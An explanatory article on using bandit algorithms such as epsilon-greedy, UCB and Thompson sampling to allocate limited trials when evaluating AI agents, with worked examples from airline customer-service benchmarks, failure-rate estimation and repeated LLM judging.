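# Bandit algorithms for allocating limited AI evaluation budgets when models and judges change

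## Evaluation as a sequence of choices under a budget

Bandit algorithms are rules for choosing, one step at a time, which of several uncertain options to try next, given the results so far. They are named after the slot machine, once nicknamed the one-armed bandit. A gambler choosing among several machines learns what each one pays only by playing it, and each play on a poor machine uses up a play that could have gone to a better one. Thompson sampling, one of the best-known rules, dates from 1933, when its inventor had clinical trials in mind (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements and recommendations.

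Someone testing an AI system is in a similar position to the gambler, because tests cost money and most of them turn up nothing. Testing costs the most for agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps and call tools along the way. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running three frontier models once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, cost between $715 and $935 per model. SWE-bench Multimodal, which has longer tasks, cost up to $2,270. A development team pays this again after every change to the prompt, the model or the software around it. Few teams can afford to run everything many times, so they have to choose what to run next.

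### The allocation loop

Take an airline's customer-service agent. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this sort, in which a language model plays the customer, the agent can use the company's tools, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. One test situation, such as a request to move a flight to another date, is a *scenario*. One run of the agent on one scenario, followed by a verdict, is a *trial*. Whatever delivers the verdict (a program here, a person or another model elsewhere) is the *judge*. The options to choose among are the *arms*, which may be scenarios, prompts, competing models or strategies for attacking a model, and the *budget* is the number of trials the evaluator can pay for. The evaluation then runs as a loop:

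1. Choose an arm.
2. Run one trial of it.
3. Get the judge's verdict.
4. Update the record for that arm.
5. Choose again, until the budget runs out.

The evaluator sees a result only for the chosen arm. A trial of the flight-change scenario gives no direct information about the refund scenario, which is why the choice in step 1 matters.

A scenario can be worth choosing twice because the same agent will often pass it on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, ten per task for each configuration. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times, so its results were mixed on roughly 37% of the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice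 of words, did not make the runs agree. Stronger models vary less. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, the weaker of two models solved 32 to 36% of cases in some but not all of three passes, compared with 7 to 8% for the stronger one.

The obvious remedy is *uniform allocation*, which gives every scenario the same number of trials, but it gets expensive quickly. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, puts the cost of 21,730 single runs on one public leaderboard at about $40,000, and of repeating everything eight times at about $320,000. Much of that money would go to confirming what a few trials had already suggested. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) recorded 824 trials of an agent on 70 of the airline scenarios and found that the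 agent never failed on 24 of them. Uniform allocation spends about 34% of its trials on those 24.

A scenario that never failed in these tests could still fail, since each scenario had between 6 and 17 trials. A scenario that truly fails 5% of the time will pass ten trials in a row about 60% of the time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario with few trials and no failures as verified safe. Evaluators can see which trials were wasted only after running them, which is the argument for deciding what to run next as the results come in.

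### Four goals that call for different allocations

Which arm to choose depends on the purpose of the trials. Four aims are easily confused: finding many failures, estimating failure rates accurately, identifying the best model, and covering many kinds of failure. Suppose an evaluator has 100 trials to divide among four scenarios with true failure rates of 0, 10, 50 and 90%, and, unrealistically, already knows these rates.

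| Aim | Never fails | Fails 10% | Fails 50% | Fails 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform allocation, for comparison | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Find the most failures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Estimate the average failure rate | 0 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| See each kind of failure once (average number of trials) | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

An evaluator who wants to find as many failures as possible should allocate the whole budget to the worst scenario. The expected number of failures is then 90, compared with 37 or 38 under uniform allocation, but the evaluator learns nothing about the other three scenarios.

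For estimation, the best allocation gives more trials to scenarios whose outcomes are less predictable. The variance of an estimated failure rate after $n$ trials is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate, and the average of the four estimates is most precise when each scenario's trials are proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The scenario that fails 90% of the time therefore gets as many trials as the one that fails 10% of the time. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that when the scenarios are a sample from a larger population, spreading the budget over more of them, with fewer trials of each, can give the most precise estimate of average accuracy, whereas a search for failures benefits from concentrating trials on fewer scenarios.

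If the goal is instead to cover every kind of defect, and each scenario exposes one kind, further failures on the same scenario add little or nothing. An evaluator who moves on after the first failure will need about 13 trials on average to see all three defects. Ten of those go to the scenario that rarely fails, which an evaluator trying to maximize the number of failures would ignore.

When the aim is to name the best model, the arms are the models themselves, and only the final recommendation counts, not the scores collected along the way. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that this aim conflicts with collecting reward. A method that keeps its running losses low tries each inferior arm only about $\log T$ times in $T$ trials. But ruling out the runner-up requires testing it repeatedly, and for error to fall as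 fast as possible, every arm needs a number of trials proportional to $T$. For large budgets, the expected gap between the best arm and the recommended one therefore shrinks exponentially in $T$ under uniform allocation, but no faster than a power of $T$ under the usual reward-collecting methods. The same paper shows that reward-collecting methods can still do better when the budget is small or moderate, as it is for most evaluators. Algorithms designed specifically to find the best arm are studied in the branch of the field called best-arm identification.

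The same loop can serve all of these aims because the evaluator chooses the reward. An evaluator looking for failures can score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) wanted estimates, so they defined the reward as the drop in uncertainty about a benchmark-wide summary, which means a pass can produce as much reward as a failure.

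### Three ways to choose the next arm

The three rules below assume the simplest aim, finding failures, with a reward of 1 for each. Under all three, the arm with the highest observed failure rate may not have the highest true rate, and an evaluator who always picks the arm with the highest observed rate may never discover the error.

**Epsilon-greedy** picks the current leader most of the time and, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, picks an arm at random. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for two of their policies and treat every untried scenario as having a failure rate of 1, so that each gets at least one trial. Its weakness is that it spreads the random tenth of the budget evenly across all arms, including those that a long run of passes has almost ruled out.

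**UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the highest total. In the standard version, UCB1, the score of arm $i$ at trial $t$ is

$$\hat p_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the failure rate observed so far on that arm and $n_i$ is the number of trials it has had. The bonus comes from a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) that limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true value. It shrinks as an arm accumulates trials and creeps up while the arm waits. At small budgets it is very large. At the hundredth trial, a scenario that has failed 50 times out of 50 scores $1 + 0.43 = 1.43$, and one that has passed four times out of four scores $0 + 1.52 = 1.52$. UCB1 picks the second. That is cautious to a fault if there are only a hundred trials to spend.

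**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each arm's failure rate, draws one random value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. When each outcome is either a failure or a pass, a convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$, which has mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta$(1,1)$ is flat, meaning every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, so it suits an arm nobody has tried. Each observed failure then adds one to $\alpha$, and each pass adds one to $\beta$.

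For example, a scenario's failure rate starts with a flat prior (the distribution held before any data) of Beta$(1,1)$, and the first four trials go failure, failure, pass, failure. The distribution moves to Beta$(2,1)$, then Beta$(3,1)$, Beta$(3,2)$ and finally Beta$(4,2)$. The final mean is $4/6$, or 0.67, which is a little closer to one half than the raw failure rate of 0.75 because of the prior. The standard deviation is still 0.18, so the evaluator is still rather uncertain about the failure rate. With 30 failures in 40 trials, the raw rate would be the same but the standard deviation would be 0.07.

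The random draw makes Thompson sampling explore while this doubt remains. It selects each arm with the probability, given the results so far, that the arm is the best one. Between the Beta$(4,2)$ scenario and an untried one, it picks the untried one a third of the time. Between the Beta$(4,2)$ scenario and one that has passed all four of its trials, now at Beta$(1,5)$, it picks the latter once in 42 draws on average.

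Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy in an example with three arms. The first arm has produced a reward in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in two of five. The second arm is almost certainly not the best, but the third might be, because it has been tried only five times. Epsilon-greedy explores these two arms equally often, whereas Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18, and the second practically never.

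### Regret and the standard guarantees

To compare such rules, theorists use *regret*, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best fixed arm. If $p^*$ is the failure rate of the arm that fails most and $p_{a_t}$ the rate of the arm chosen at trial $t$, then

$$R(T) = p^*\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{a_t}.$$

In the example with four scenarios, the best arm yields 0.9 failures per trial and uniform allocation yields 0.375, so uniform allocation loses 0.525 failures per trial for as long as it runs. Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ keeps losing at least a tenth of that per trial, which is why *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives only a linear regret bound for a constant $\varepsilon$. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $1/t$ avoids this linear growth. However, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) note in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed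 Bandit Problems* that the schedule depends on a guess at the smallest gap between the best arm and the others, and that performance drops quickly if the guess is poor.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling do better without that guess. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the best arm's failure rate and that of arm $i$. If the gaps stay fixed while the budget grows, regret grows only with $\log T$. For UCB1 the bound is

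$$8\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i.$$

It takes on the order of $\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ trials to tell arm $i$ from the best arm, and each trial adds $\Delta_i$ to the expected regret, so arm $i$ contributes on the order of $\ln T/\Delta_i$ in total. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, also proved a logarithmic bound for Thompson sampling, with a leading term that can be made arbitrarily close to the smallest that any good algorithm can achieve.

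The logarithmic bound grows without limit as a gap shrinks, but choosing an arm with a tiny gap adds little regret. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, balances the two effects. With $K$ arms, those within some small distance $\delta$ of the best add at most $\delta T$ regret in total, and the rest add on the order of $(K/\delta)\log T$. Setting the two equal gives a worst case of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$, whatever the gaps are. No algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$, and Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, describe a variant of UCB that removes the extra logarithmic factor.

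These theorems give an evaluator little assurance at realistic budgets. The explicit worst-case bound for UCB1 is $10\sqrt{(K-1)T\ln T}$. For 70 scenarios and 824 trials, that is about 6,200 lost failures, when nobody can lose more than 824. The bound drops below the number of trials only once the budget passes roughly 78,000 trials. The theorems describe how losses grow in the long run, so experiments are needed to show whether a method helps with 50 or 500 trials.

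### What "stationary" assumes

All of these guarantees also require the outcomes to be *stationary*, meaning that every trial of an arm is an independent draw with the same probabilities throughout the evaluation. A scenario that fails at random half the time is stationary as long as its probability of failure stays at one half. In an AI evaluation, that probability depends on the model, the scenario and the judge.

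The model must stay the same, including its weights, standing instructions, tools, sampling settings and any filters around it. The scenario must also stay the same, with the same request, the same starting database, nothing left over from earlier trials and, if a language model plays the customer, the same language model. The judge must be exactly as likely next week as today to mark a given transcript a failure. Kher and colleagues mention in a footnote that if the judge is itself random, the probability being estimated belongs to the whole evaluation pipeline and not to the model alone. The bandit algorithm receives only verdicts, so it cannot distinguish a stricter judge from a worse model.

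None of the three rules checks any of this. The Beta distribution stores only two counts, not when each result occurred. If a scenario fails three times on Monday, the developer repairs the fault overnight, and the scenario passes on Tuesday, the distribution is Beta$(4,2)$ with a mean of 0.67, the same as if all four results had come from an unchanged system.

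## Choosing which scenarios to run in order to find serious failures

A search for failures that gives each one a reward of 1 ignores how much damage a failure does. A customer can ask again if an airline's agent misstates a baggage allowance, but may lose the seat if the agent cancels the wrong ticket. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury designed a policy for choosing scenarios that accounts for this difference. It extends Thompson sampling with a fixed impact score for the harm a failure would do and a prediction of how likely each scenario is to fail, made from its description before anyone has run it. Bandit algorithms that use such descriptions are called contextual. The policy aims to maximize the total of impact-weighted failures, so one failure on a scenario with an impact of 5 counts as much as five failures on a scenario with an impact of 1.

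### From a scenario's description to a choice

A hand-written rule assigns each scenario an impact score. The score is 5 if the agent is expected to take an irreversible action, 4 if the agent must change the database and the task also involves a payment or needs the customer's confirmation, 3 if the agent must change the database without either of these, and 1 if the agent only has to look something up. Trial results do not change the score during the evaluation.

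The prediction uses 17 features that a program extracts from the task definition. They include whether the task involves a payment, a date change or a cabin change; the number of passengers; whether an airline policy restricts the request; and a keyword-based estimate of how ambiguous the wording is. None uses trial results, because the selection policy needs the features before the first trial. Three features have the same value in every scenario, so only the other 14 can distinguish scenarios.

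Features like these may be informative. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) compared runs by three newer models on the airline tasks with correct runs of the same tasks. Each extra mismatch in the number of database-changing actions cut the odds of success by 87 to 96%, while each extra mismatch in the number of lookups cut them by only 4 to 19%. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark scores runs by checking the final database.

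After every trial, the policy fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from features, to all the results so far. This gives a predicted failure probability $q_i$ for every scenario, including those nobody has run. The policy then treats the prediction as a small number of imaginary trials, known as pseudo-counts, and adds them to the real ones. If scenario $i$ has failed $f_i$ times in $n_i$ trials, the distribution for its failure rate is

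$$\text{Beta}\big(1+\lambda q_i+f_i,\;\; 1+\lambda(1-q_i)+n_i-f_i\big).$$

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury set the weight $\lambda$ to 2, so the prediction counts for only as much as two real trials. Whatever the regression predicts, the mean for an untried scenario stays between 0.25 and 0.75, and after ten real trials the scenario's own results count five times as much as the prediction. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the features and leaves ordinary Thompson sampling with impact scores.

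To choose, the policy draws one value $\tilde\theta_i$ from each distribution, multiplies it by the impact score $I_i$, and runs the scenario with the largest product $I_i\tilde\theta_i$. Suppose it has to choose between a cancellation that seldom fails and a baggage question that often does:

| | Cancellation | Baggage question |
|---|---|---|
| Impact score | 5 | 1 |
| Failures so far | 1 in 10 trials | 8 in 10 trials |
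| Predicted failure probability | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Distribution | Beta(2.5, 11.5) | Beta(10, 4) |
| Mean failure rate | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Impact × mean | 0.89 | 0.71 |

If the draws are 0.20 for the cancellation and 0.70 for the baggage question, the products are 1.00 and 0.70, and the policy runs the cancellation. If the draws are 0.12 and 0.75, the products are 0.60 and 0.75, and it runs the baggage question. Over many draws, the policy runs the cancellation about six times in ten.

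Multiplying impact by the observed failure rate would instead favour the baggage question, by 0.8 to 0.5. The policy chooses the cancellation because the flat prior and the prediction together amount to four imaginary trials, which raise the cancellation's estimated failure rate from 0.10 to 0.18, and the impact score multiplies that increase by five. If the observed rates are the true ones, the baggage question is the better choice for this objective, and further trials of the cancellation will gradually shift the policy towards the baggage question. A lookup's impact multiplied by its drawn failure rate can never exceed 1, so an irreversible scenario with a draw above 0.2 ranks above every lookup.

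### Testing the policy on recorded trials

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the policy by offline replay, which compares policies on existing results and so needs no new model calls. They shuffled the results of their 824 recorded trials within each of the 70 airline scenarios. Whenever a policy chose a scenario, it received that scenario's next unused result. They ran the replay with 30 different shuffles, using the same 30 for every policy so that none benefited from a luckier order.

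They compared six policies: uniform allocation, random allocation, two epsilon-greedy heuristics and two versions of Thompson sampling. One heuristic favours the highest observed failure rate, and the other the highest product of impact and observed failure rate. Both versions of Thompson sampling use the impact scores, but only one uses the 17 features. The policies are measured against an "oracle" that selects the most valuable of all the recorded results. Because the oracle has access to every trial's outcome in advance, including those decided by chance, a real policy could not be expected to match it on a small budget.

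The table gives the impact-weighted failures that each policy found, as a percentage of the oracle's total.

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24.9 | 26.4 | 37.0 | 81.2 |
| Random | 23.9 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 82.4 |
| Failure rate | 66.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 99.9 |
| Impact × failure rate | 82.1 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 99.9 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 81.8 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |
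| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1 | 79.7 | 90.1 | 99.7 |

With 50 trials, the full method reached 86% of the oracle's total, while uniform allocation reached 25%. The full method spent 2.8% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed, compared with 34% for uniform allocation. The paper's cost figures imply that the full method found about 44 failures with an average impact of 4.9, while uniform allocation found about 22 with an average impact of 2.9.

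A simple heuristic achieves most of this gain without Thompson sampling or the features. Of the 61 percentage points between uniform allocation and the full method, about 42 come from favouring scenarios with high observed failure rates and another 16 from multiplying those rates by impact. This heuristic reaches 82%, and the rest of the method adds four points. The heuristic does well early because it treats untried scenarios as certain to fail, so it first runs the ones with irreversible actions.

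The features help only at the start. At 50 trials, Thompson sampling with the features scored 10.9 more points of impact than without them, equivalent to about two severe failures. At 100 trials, the gain was 9.7 points. From 150 trials onwards, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury could not distinguish the difference from chance. This fits the design, since the regression is the only source of information about a scenario that nobody has run, and it matters less once the scenario has its own results. The gain does not seem to come from features that repeat the impact score, because removing the four that determine that score made no detectable difference.

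The random draws of Thompson sampling help later in the run. The full method beat the impact-times-failure-rate heuristic by 76.1 points at 300 trials and 45.8 at 500, while the two versions of Thompson sampling scored about the same. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury attribute the heuristic's lower scores to its fixed exploration rate, which stays at a tenth however many results it has collected. The heuristic's formula may also contribute. A scenario that passes its first trial has an observed failure rate of zero and therefore a score of zero, whatever its impact, so only random exploration can select it again. Thirty random trials spread over 70 scenarios give it roughly a one-in-three chance of another run. After the same pass, Thompson sampling without features would still estimate the scenario's mean failure rate at one third.

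Between those two ranges, at 100 and 150 trials, the simple heuristic did slightly better than the full method, though chance could explain the margins. These results therefore give a team that can run 100 trials no reason to build the more complicated policy.

All four adaptive policies converge by 700 trials because the replay has a limited number of recorded trials. By then they have used 85% of those trials and found nearly every recorded failure. The full method spends 23% of its trials on scenarios that never fail, up from 2.8%, because few other trials are left. A live evaluation can keep running a failing scenario until the budget runs out, so the results at 700 trials are not evidence that adaptive allocation stops helping at large budgets.

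Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also report five times as much impact-weighted failure per dollar as uniform allocation at 50 trials. That figure includes only the cost of the simulated customer, which was less than ten cents for either policy, not the cost of running the agent.

### Finding the same failure again

The objective gives full credit for every failure, including repeated failures on the same scenario. Fewer than half of the recorded trials were failures, so a policy is unlikely to find 44 failures in 50 trials without returning to scenarios that have already failed. The oracle's totals imply that the record contains at most 85 failures with an impact of 5. With about 12 trials per scenario, about eight scenarios that nearly always fail would account for all of them.

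Uniform allocation, by contrast, ran 50 different scenarios once each, so its roughly 22 failures each came from a different scenario. For an evaluator who wants a list of things to fix, uniform allocation probably produced the longer list, although its items were less serious on average. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure. The repeated trials still have some use because they show whether a severe failure happens every time or only occasionally.

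Software testers faced this problem years earlier with fuzzing, which means feeding a program randomly altered inputs until something breaks. Woo (2013), in *Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing*, treated each pair of a program and a starting file as an arm and counted only unique bugs. Standard bandit algorithms suit this poorly because a program has a finite number of bugs, so even a productive arm eventually stops yielding new ones. Woo's team fuzzed 200 pairs for ten days each, using 48,000 hours of processor time, then replayed the logs to compare 26 scheduling algorithms, much as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury later did with agents. Woo recommended an algorithm that favours pairs with many bugs found per unit of time. It found on average 1.5 times as many unique bugs as the scheduler in a leading fuzzing tool.

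*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rewarded only inputs that made the program follow a new path through its code. Each discovery left fewer paths to find and lowered the chance of the next reward, so the rewards were non-stationary even though the programs did not change during testing. In tests on 14 programs, the fuzzer covered 214% as many paths as AFL, a widely used fuzzer, with 32% fewer test cases.

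An evaluator of agents could do the same by giving a scenario its impact score the first time it exposes a failure, and much less or nothing when the same failure recurs. Deciding whether two failures are the same is harder. Fuzzing tools can sort crashes by the bug that caused them, but a failed conversation about a refund has no such label, so someone has to read the transcript or pay a model to read it.

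### Broken tests and mislabelled risks

A policy that searches for failures will also favor broken tests. If a scenario's answer key is wrong, a competent agent fails every time, so the scenario appears to be the best arm available. This is a serious concern for the replay because it used the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench unmodified, along with 20 others. The *Benchmark* page for the original tasks on Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in the grading or description of 24 of the 50.

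Cuadron and colleagues describe an airline task whose answer key violates the airline's own policy. The policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, but the key requires a $150 certificate without either step, so an agent that follows the policy fails. When they corrected the airline tasks and filled in missing details in the customers' instructions, GPT-5's success rate rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, which eliminated about three fifths of its apparent failures without any change to the model. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury do not separate failures of this kind from genuine ones, so part of their 86% may consist of faulty tests.

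Checking a scenario after its first failure, before repeating it, would keep a broken scenario from using up the budget. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one suitable procedure, in which a language model reads the full transcript, the written policy and the answer key of a failed run. The model first checks whether the agent broke an explicit rule and whether it did what the customer asked. It then looks for faults in the test, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy or accepts only one reading of an ambiguous request.

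A passing result can also be misleading. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. In many of those tasks the correct response is to refuse a request, and the scoring program checks only that the database is unchanged. So some of the 24 scenarios that never failed may have weak checks.

The impact rule can also underrate scenarios in which the agent should refuse a request, because it scores the correct action rather than the damage a wrong one could do. If a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct solution changes nothing in the database. Read literally, the rule therefore gives the scenario a score of 1, the same as a baggage question, even though the likely failure is an unauthorised payment. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a badly specified impact score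 could make the policy systematically neglect serious scenarios. Running more trials would not correct this, because the scores never change. A better rule would score the worst action the agent could plausibly take.

### How far the result carries

The evidence comes from one domain and one agent. The 30 replicates reshuffle the same 824 results, so the paper's very small p-values rule out a lucky order of trials as the explanation, but they don't show whether the policies would rank the same way with a bank's agent or a different model.

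The agent was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and it failed about 43% of the time. Text agents with reasoning succeed on about 85% of tasks in the 2026 edition of Yao and colleagues' benchmark, which includes corrected tasks. If failures were rarer, uniform allocation would waste more of its trials, but an adaptive policy would also have less to learn from. A scenario that fails 5% of the time takes 20 trials on average to produce its first failure, which is two fifths of a 50-trial budget. This replay doesn't show which effect would be larger.

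The policy also treats scenarios as independent arms, linked only through the regression. Two scenarios that depend on the same refund rule will often fail for the same reason, so a failure on one should raise the estimate for the other by more than two imaginary trials can. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury suggest extending the policy with a hierarchical model, in which related scenarios share evidence.

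Replay also assumes that the order of the trials does not affect their outcomes. The 824 results came from batches run separately, and shuffling them would have hidden any change in the model between batches. The replay therefore cannot show how well the policy would work after a model update, which can suddenly make its accumulated counts wrong. This matters because the paper recommends the method for teams that test again after every change.

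Even if nothing changes, the policy leaves much of the system untested. With only 50 trials, at least 20 of the 70 scenarios get none. The policy ran an average of only 1.4 trials across the 24 scenarios that never failed in the full record, so on average at least 22 of them went untested. The evaluator therefore has no evidence that those scenarios are safe. A few passes would not be enough to show that either. By the rule of three, a rule of thumb that Woo uses, a scenario that passes $n$ trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or about 18% after 17 passes. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury therefore recommend a separate budget for estimating reliability, with trials spread uniformly across the scenarios.

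## Choosing which prompts to repeat in order to estimate failure rates

Running every prompt the same number of times is a safe way to estimate reliability, but once a prompt has passed all 40 of its trials, another pass barely changes the estimate. Kher and colleagues treat each prompt in a benchmark as an arm, and their algorithm chooses which prompts to run again. The reward is the drop in uncertainty about a benchmark-wide summary, so the algorithm sends trials to the prompts that could still change that summary.

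### What one more trial is worth

Every prompt has a Beta distribution for its pass rate, which is one minus its failure rate. The evaluator chooses how to summarise the benchmark in a single number. Kher and colleagues mainly use the count of prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold $\nu$. With $\nu = 0.9$, this is the number of tasks that an agent completes more than nine times out of ten.

Let $\gamma_m$ be the probability, given the results so far, that prompt $m$ does not exceed the threshold. The prompt adds either 0 or 1 to the count, so it contributes $\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)$ to the variance. If the prompts are independent, the variance of the count $W$ is

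$$\operatorname{Var}(W)=\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m).$$

A trial of prompt $m$ changes only that prompt's term. Write $\gamma_m^{+}$ for the new probability after a pass and $\gamma_m^{-}$ for the new probability after a failure. If the true pass rate is $\theta_m$, the expected fall in variance is

$$\gamma_m(1-\gamma_m)-\big[\theta_m\,\gamma_m^{+}(1-\gamma_m^{+})+(1-\theta_m)\,\gamma_m^{-}(1-\gamma_m^{-})\big].$$

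Nobody knows $\theta_m$, so the algorithm needs a stand-in. The greedy version uses the mean of the Beta distribution, and the Thompson version uses a random draw from it. Both run the prompt with the largest expected fall. Here are three prompts under a flat prior, with the threshold at 0.9 and the greedy stand-in:

| Results so far | Chance that the pass rate exceeds 0.9 | Variance now | Expected fall from one more trial |
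|---|---|---|---|
| 9 passes in 9 trials | 0.65 | 0.227 | 0.012 |
| No trials | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| 5 passes in 10 trials | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | below 0.0003 |

The greedy version runs the first prompt. The third prompt is the least predictable of the three, so an evaluator estimating the average failure rate would want to repeat it often. Repeating it would add very little to this count, because ten trials have almost ruled out a pass rate above 0.9.

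### Results on four benchmarks

Kher and colleagues tested both versions against uniform allocation on four benchmarks. The last column gives the share of model runs that the greedy version saved while reaching the same accuracy.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as a pass | Threshold | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 27 | GPT-5.4 nano answers a web-research question correctly | 0.9 | 43–44% |
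| ALFWorld | 15 | GPT-5.4 mini completes a simulated household task | 0.9 | 43–44% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | A judge prefers GPT-4o mini's answer to GPT-4.1 nano's | 0.75 | over 50% |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | GPT-4o mini refuses a harmful request | 0.95 | none |

The count can give developers information missing from a single run. On GAIA, one run passed 17 of the 27 questions, but the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was only six. On MT-Bench, the two models looked tied on average, but the judge reliably preferred GPT-4o mini on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano on about 20 others.

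The savings were measured in 1,000 replays of stored results, and their size depends on what counts as the right answer. Kher and colleagues measured error against the estimate an evaluator would hold after seeing every stored result. With ten runs per prompt, uniform allocation's error was 3.4 times the greedy version's on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead used a simple count of the prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. That count is itself noisy, since the agentic benchmarks had only 20 stored runs per prompt. The experiments therefore show that the greedy version quickly reaches the estimate that all the stored results would give, but they are much weaker evidence that it gets closer to the truth. On MT-Bench, which had 100 stored runs per prompt, the advantage was nearly the same by either measure.

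On JailbreakBench, the greedy version spreads its trials much as uniform allocation does when the refusal-rate threshold is 0.95, because almost every prompt needs many trials. The model refused 95 of the 100 requests more than 95% of the time. Under a flat prior, a prompt needs 58 refusals in a row before the evaluator can be 95% sure that its refusal rate exceeds 0.95. At a threshold of 0.8, 13 refusals in a row are enough, so the greedy version can give more trials to the few doubtful prompts. The saving was 54% at 0.8 and up to 84% at lower thresholds.

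The greedy version was slightly more efficient than Thompson sampling. Random draws helped in the search for failures because a purely greedy policy that is rewarded for finding failures can abandon a bad scenario after one lucky pass. Here the reward is a fall in uncertainty, so a prompt with few results can attract trials without added randomness. The formula above is also linear in $\theta_m$, so using the mean gives exactly the expected fall under the current Beta distribution, while a random draw adds noise. For the untried prompt in the example, the correct value is 0.008, but the Thompson version can assign anything from about −0.06 to 0.08.

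The greedy version can still be slow to try every prompt. On JailbreakBench, it had run only 26% of the prompts after 100 trials and needed about 400 trials to run them all. Until a prompt was run, its estimate came entirely from the prior.

### Comparing two systems

An evaluator who runs the greedy version separately on two systems will usually repeat different prompts for each, so part of the measured difference between the systems may come from how the repeats were allocated. Kher and colleagues avoid this with a paired rule. For each prompt, they add the expected reductions in variance for the two systems, then run both systems on the prompt with the largest sum.

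A simulation tested the paired rule on 50 prompts. Both systems rarely passed 34 of them and nearly always passed another six. On the remaining ten, one system passed 60% of the time and the other 99%. With 25 trials per system, the paired rule picked the better system in 84.1% of simulations, compared with 73.5% for uniform allocation. Running the greedy version separately for each system raised this to 91.8%, but the two systems received matching trials in only 6% of simulations. The paired rule thus gives up some accuracy to keep the two systems' trials matched. These results come from a single set of invented pass rates, with the differences between systems concentrated in a fifth of the prompts.

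### Repeating the judge instead of the system

Sometimes the system's answer is fixed and the noise comes from the judge. A language model asked to score the same answer from 0 to 4 may give a 2 on one call and a 4 on the next. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) treats each answer as an arm and each call to the judge as a trial. The goal is to keep the largest error across all answers small, so that no answer gets a badly wrong score.

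If answer $i$ has score variance $\sigma_i^2$ and has received $n_i$ calls, its average score has variance $\sigma_i^2/n_i$. Their rule sends the next call to the answer for which this is largest. The calls end up proportional to $\sigma_i^2$, which makes the averages about equally precise. (Estimating the overall mean instead calls for trials proportional to $\sigma_i$, as in the example with four scenarios.) With $K$ answers, $B$ calls and known variances, the largest error is at most

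$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the noise has no heavier tails than a normal distribution. For uniform allocation, the same argument puts $K$ times the largest variance in place of the sum. The method therefore gains most when a few answers are much noisier than the rest.

The variances are unknown, so Saha and colleagues estimate them in a uniform warm-up, then use an upper confidence bound on each variance in place of the true value. They tested this method on 1,000 answers from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human-rated responses. Two small models had scored each answer 30 times on each of four qualities, and each simulated call drew one of these scores at random.

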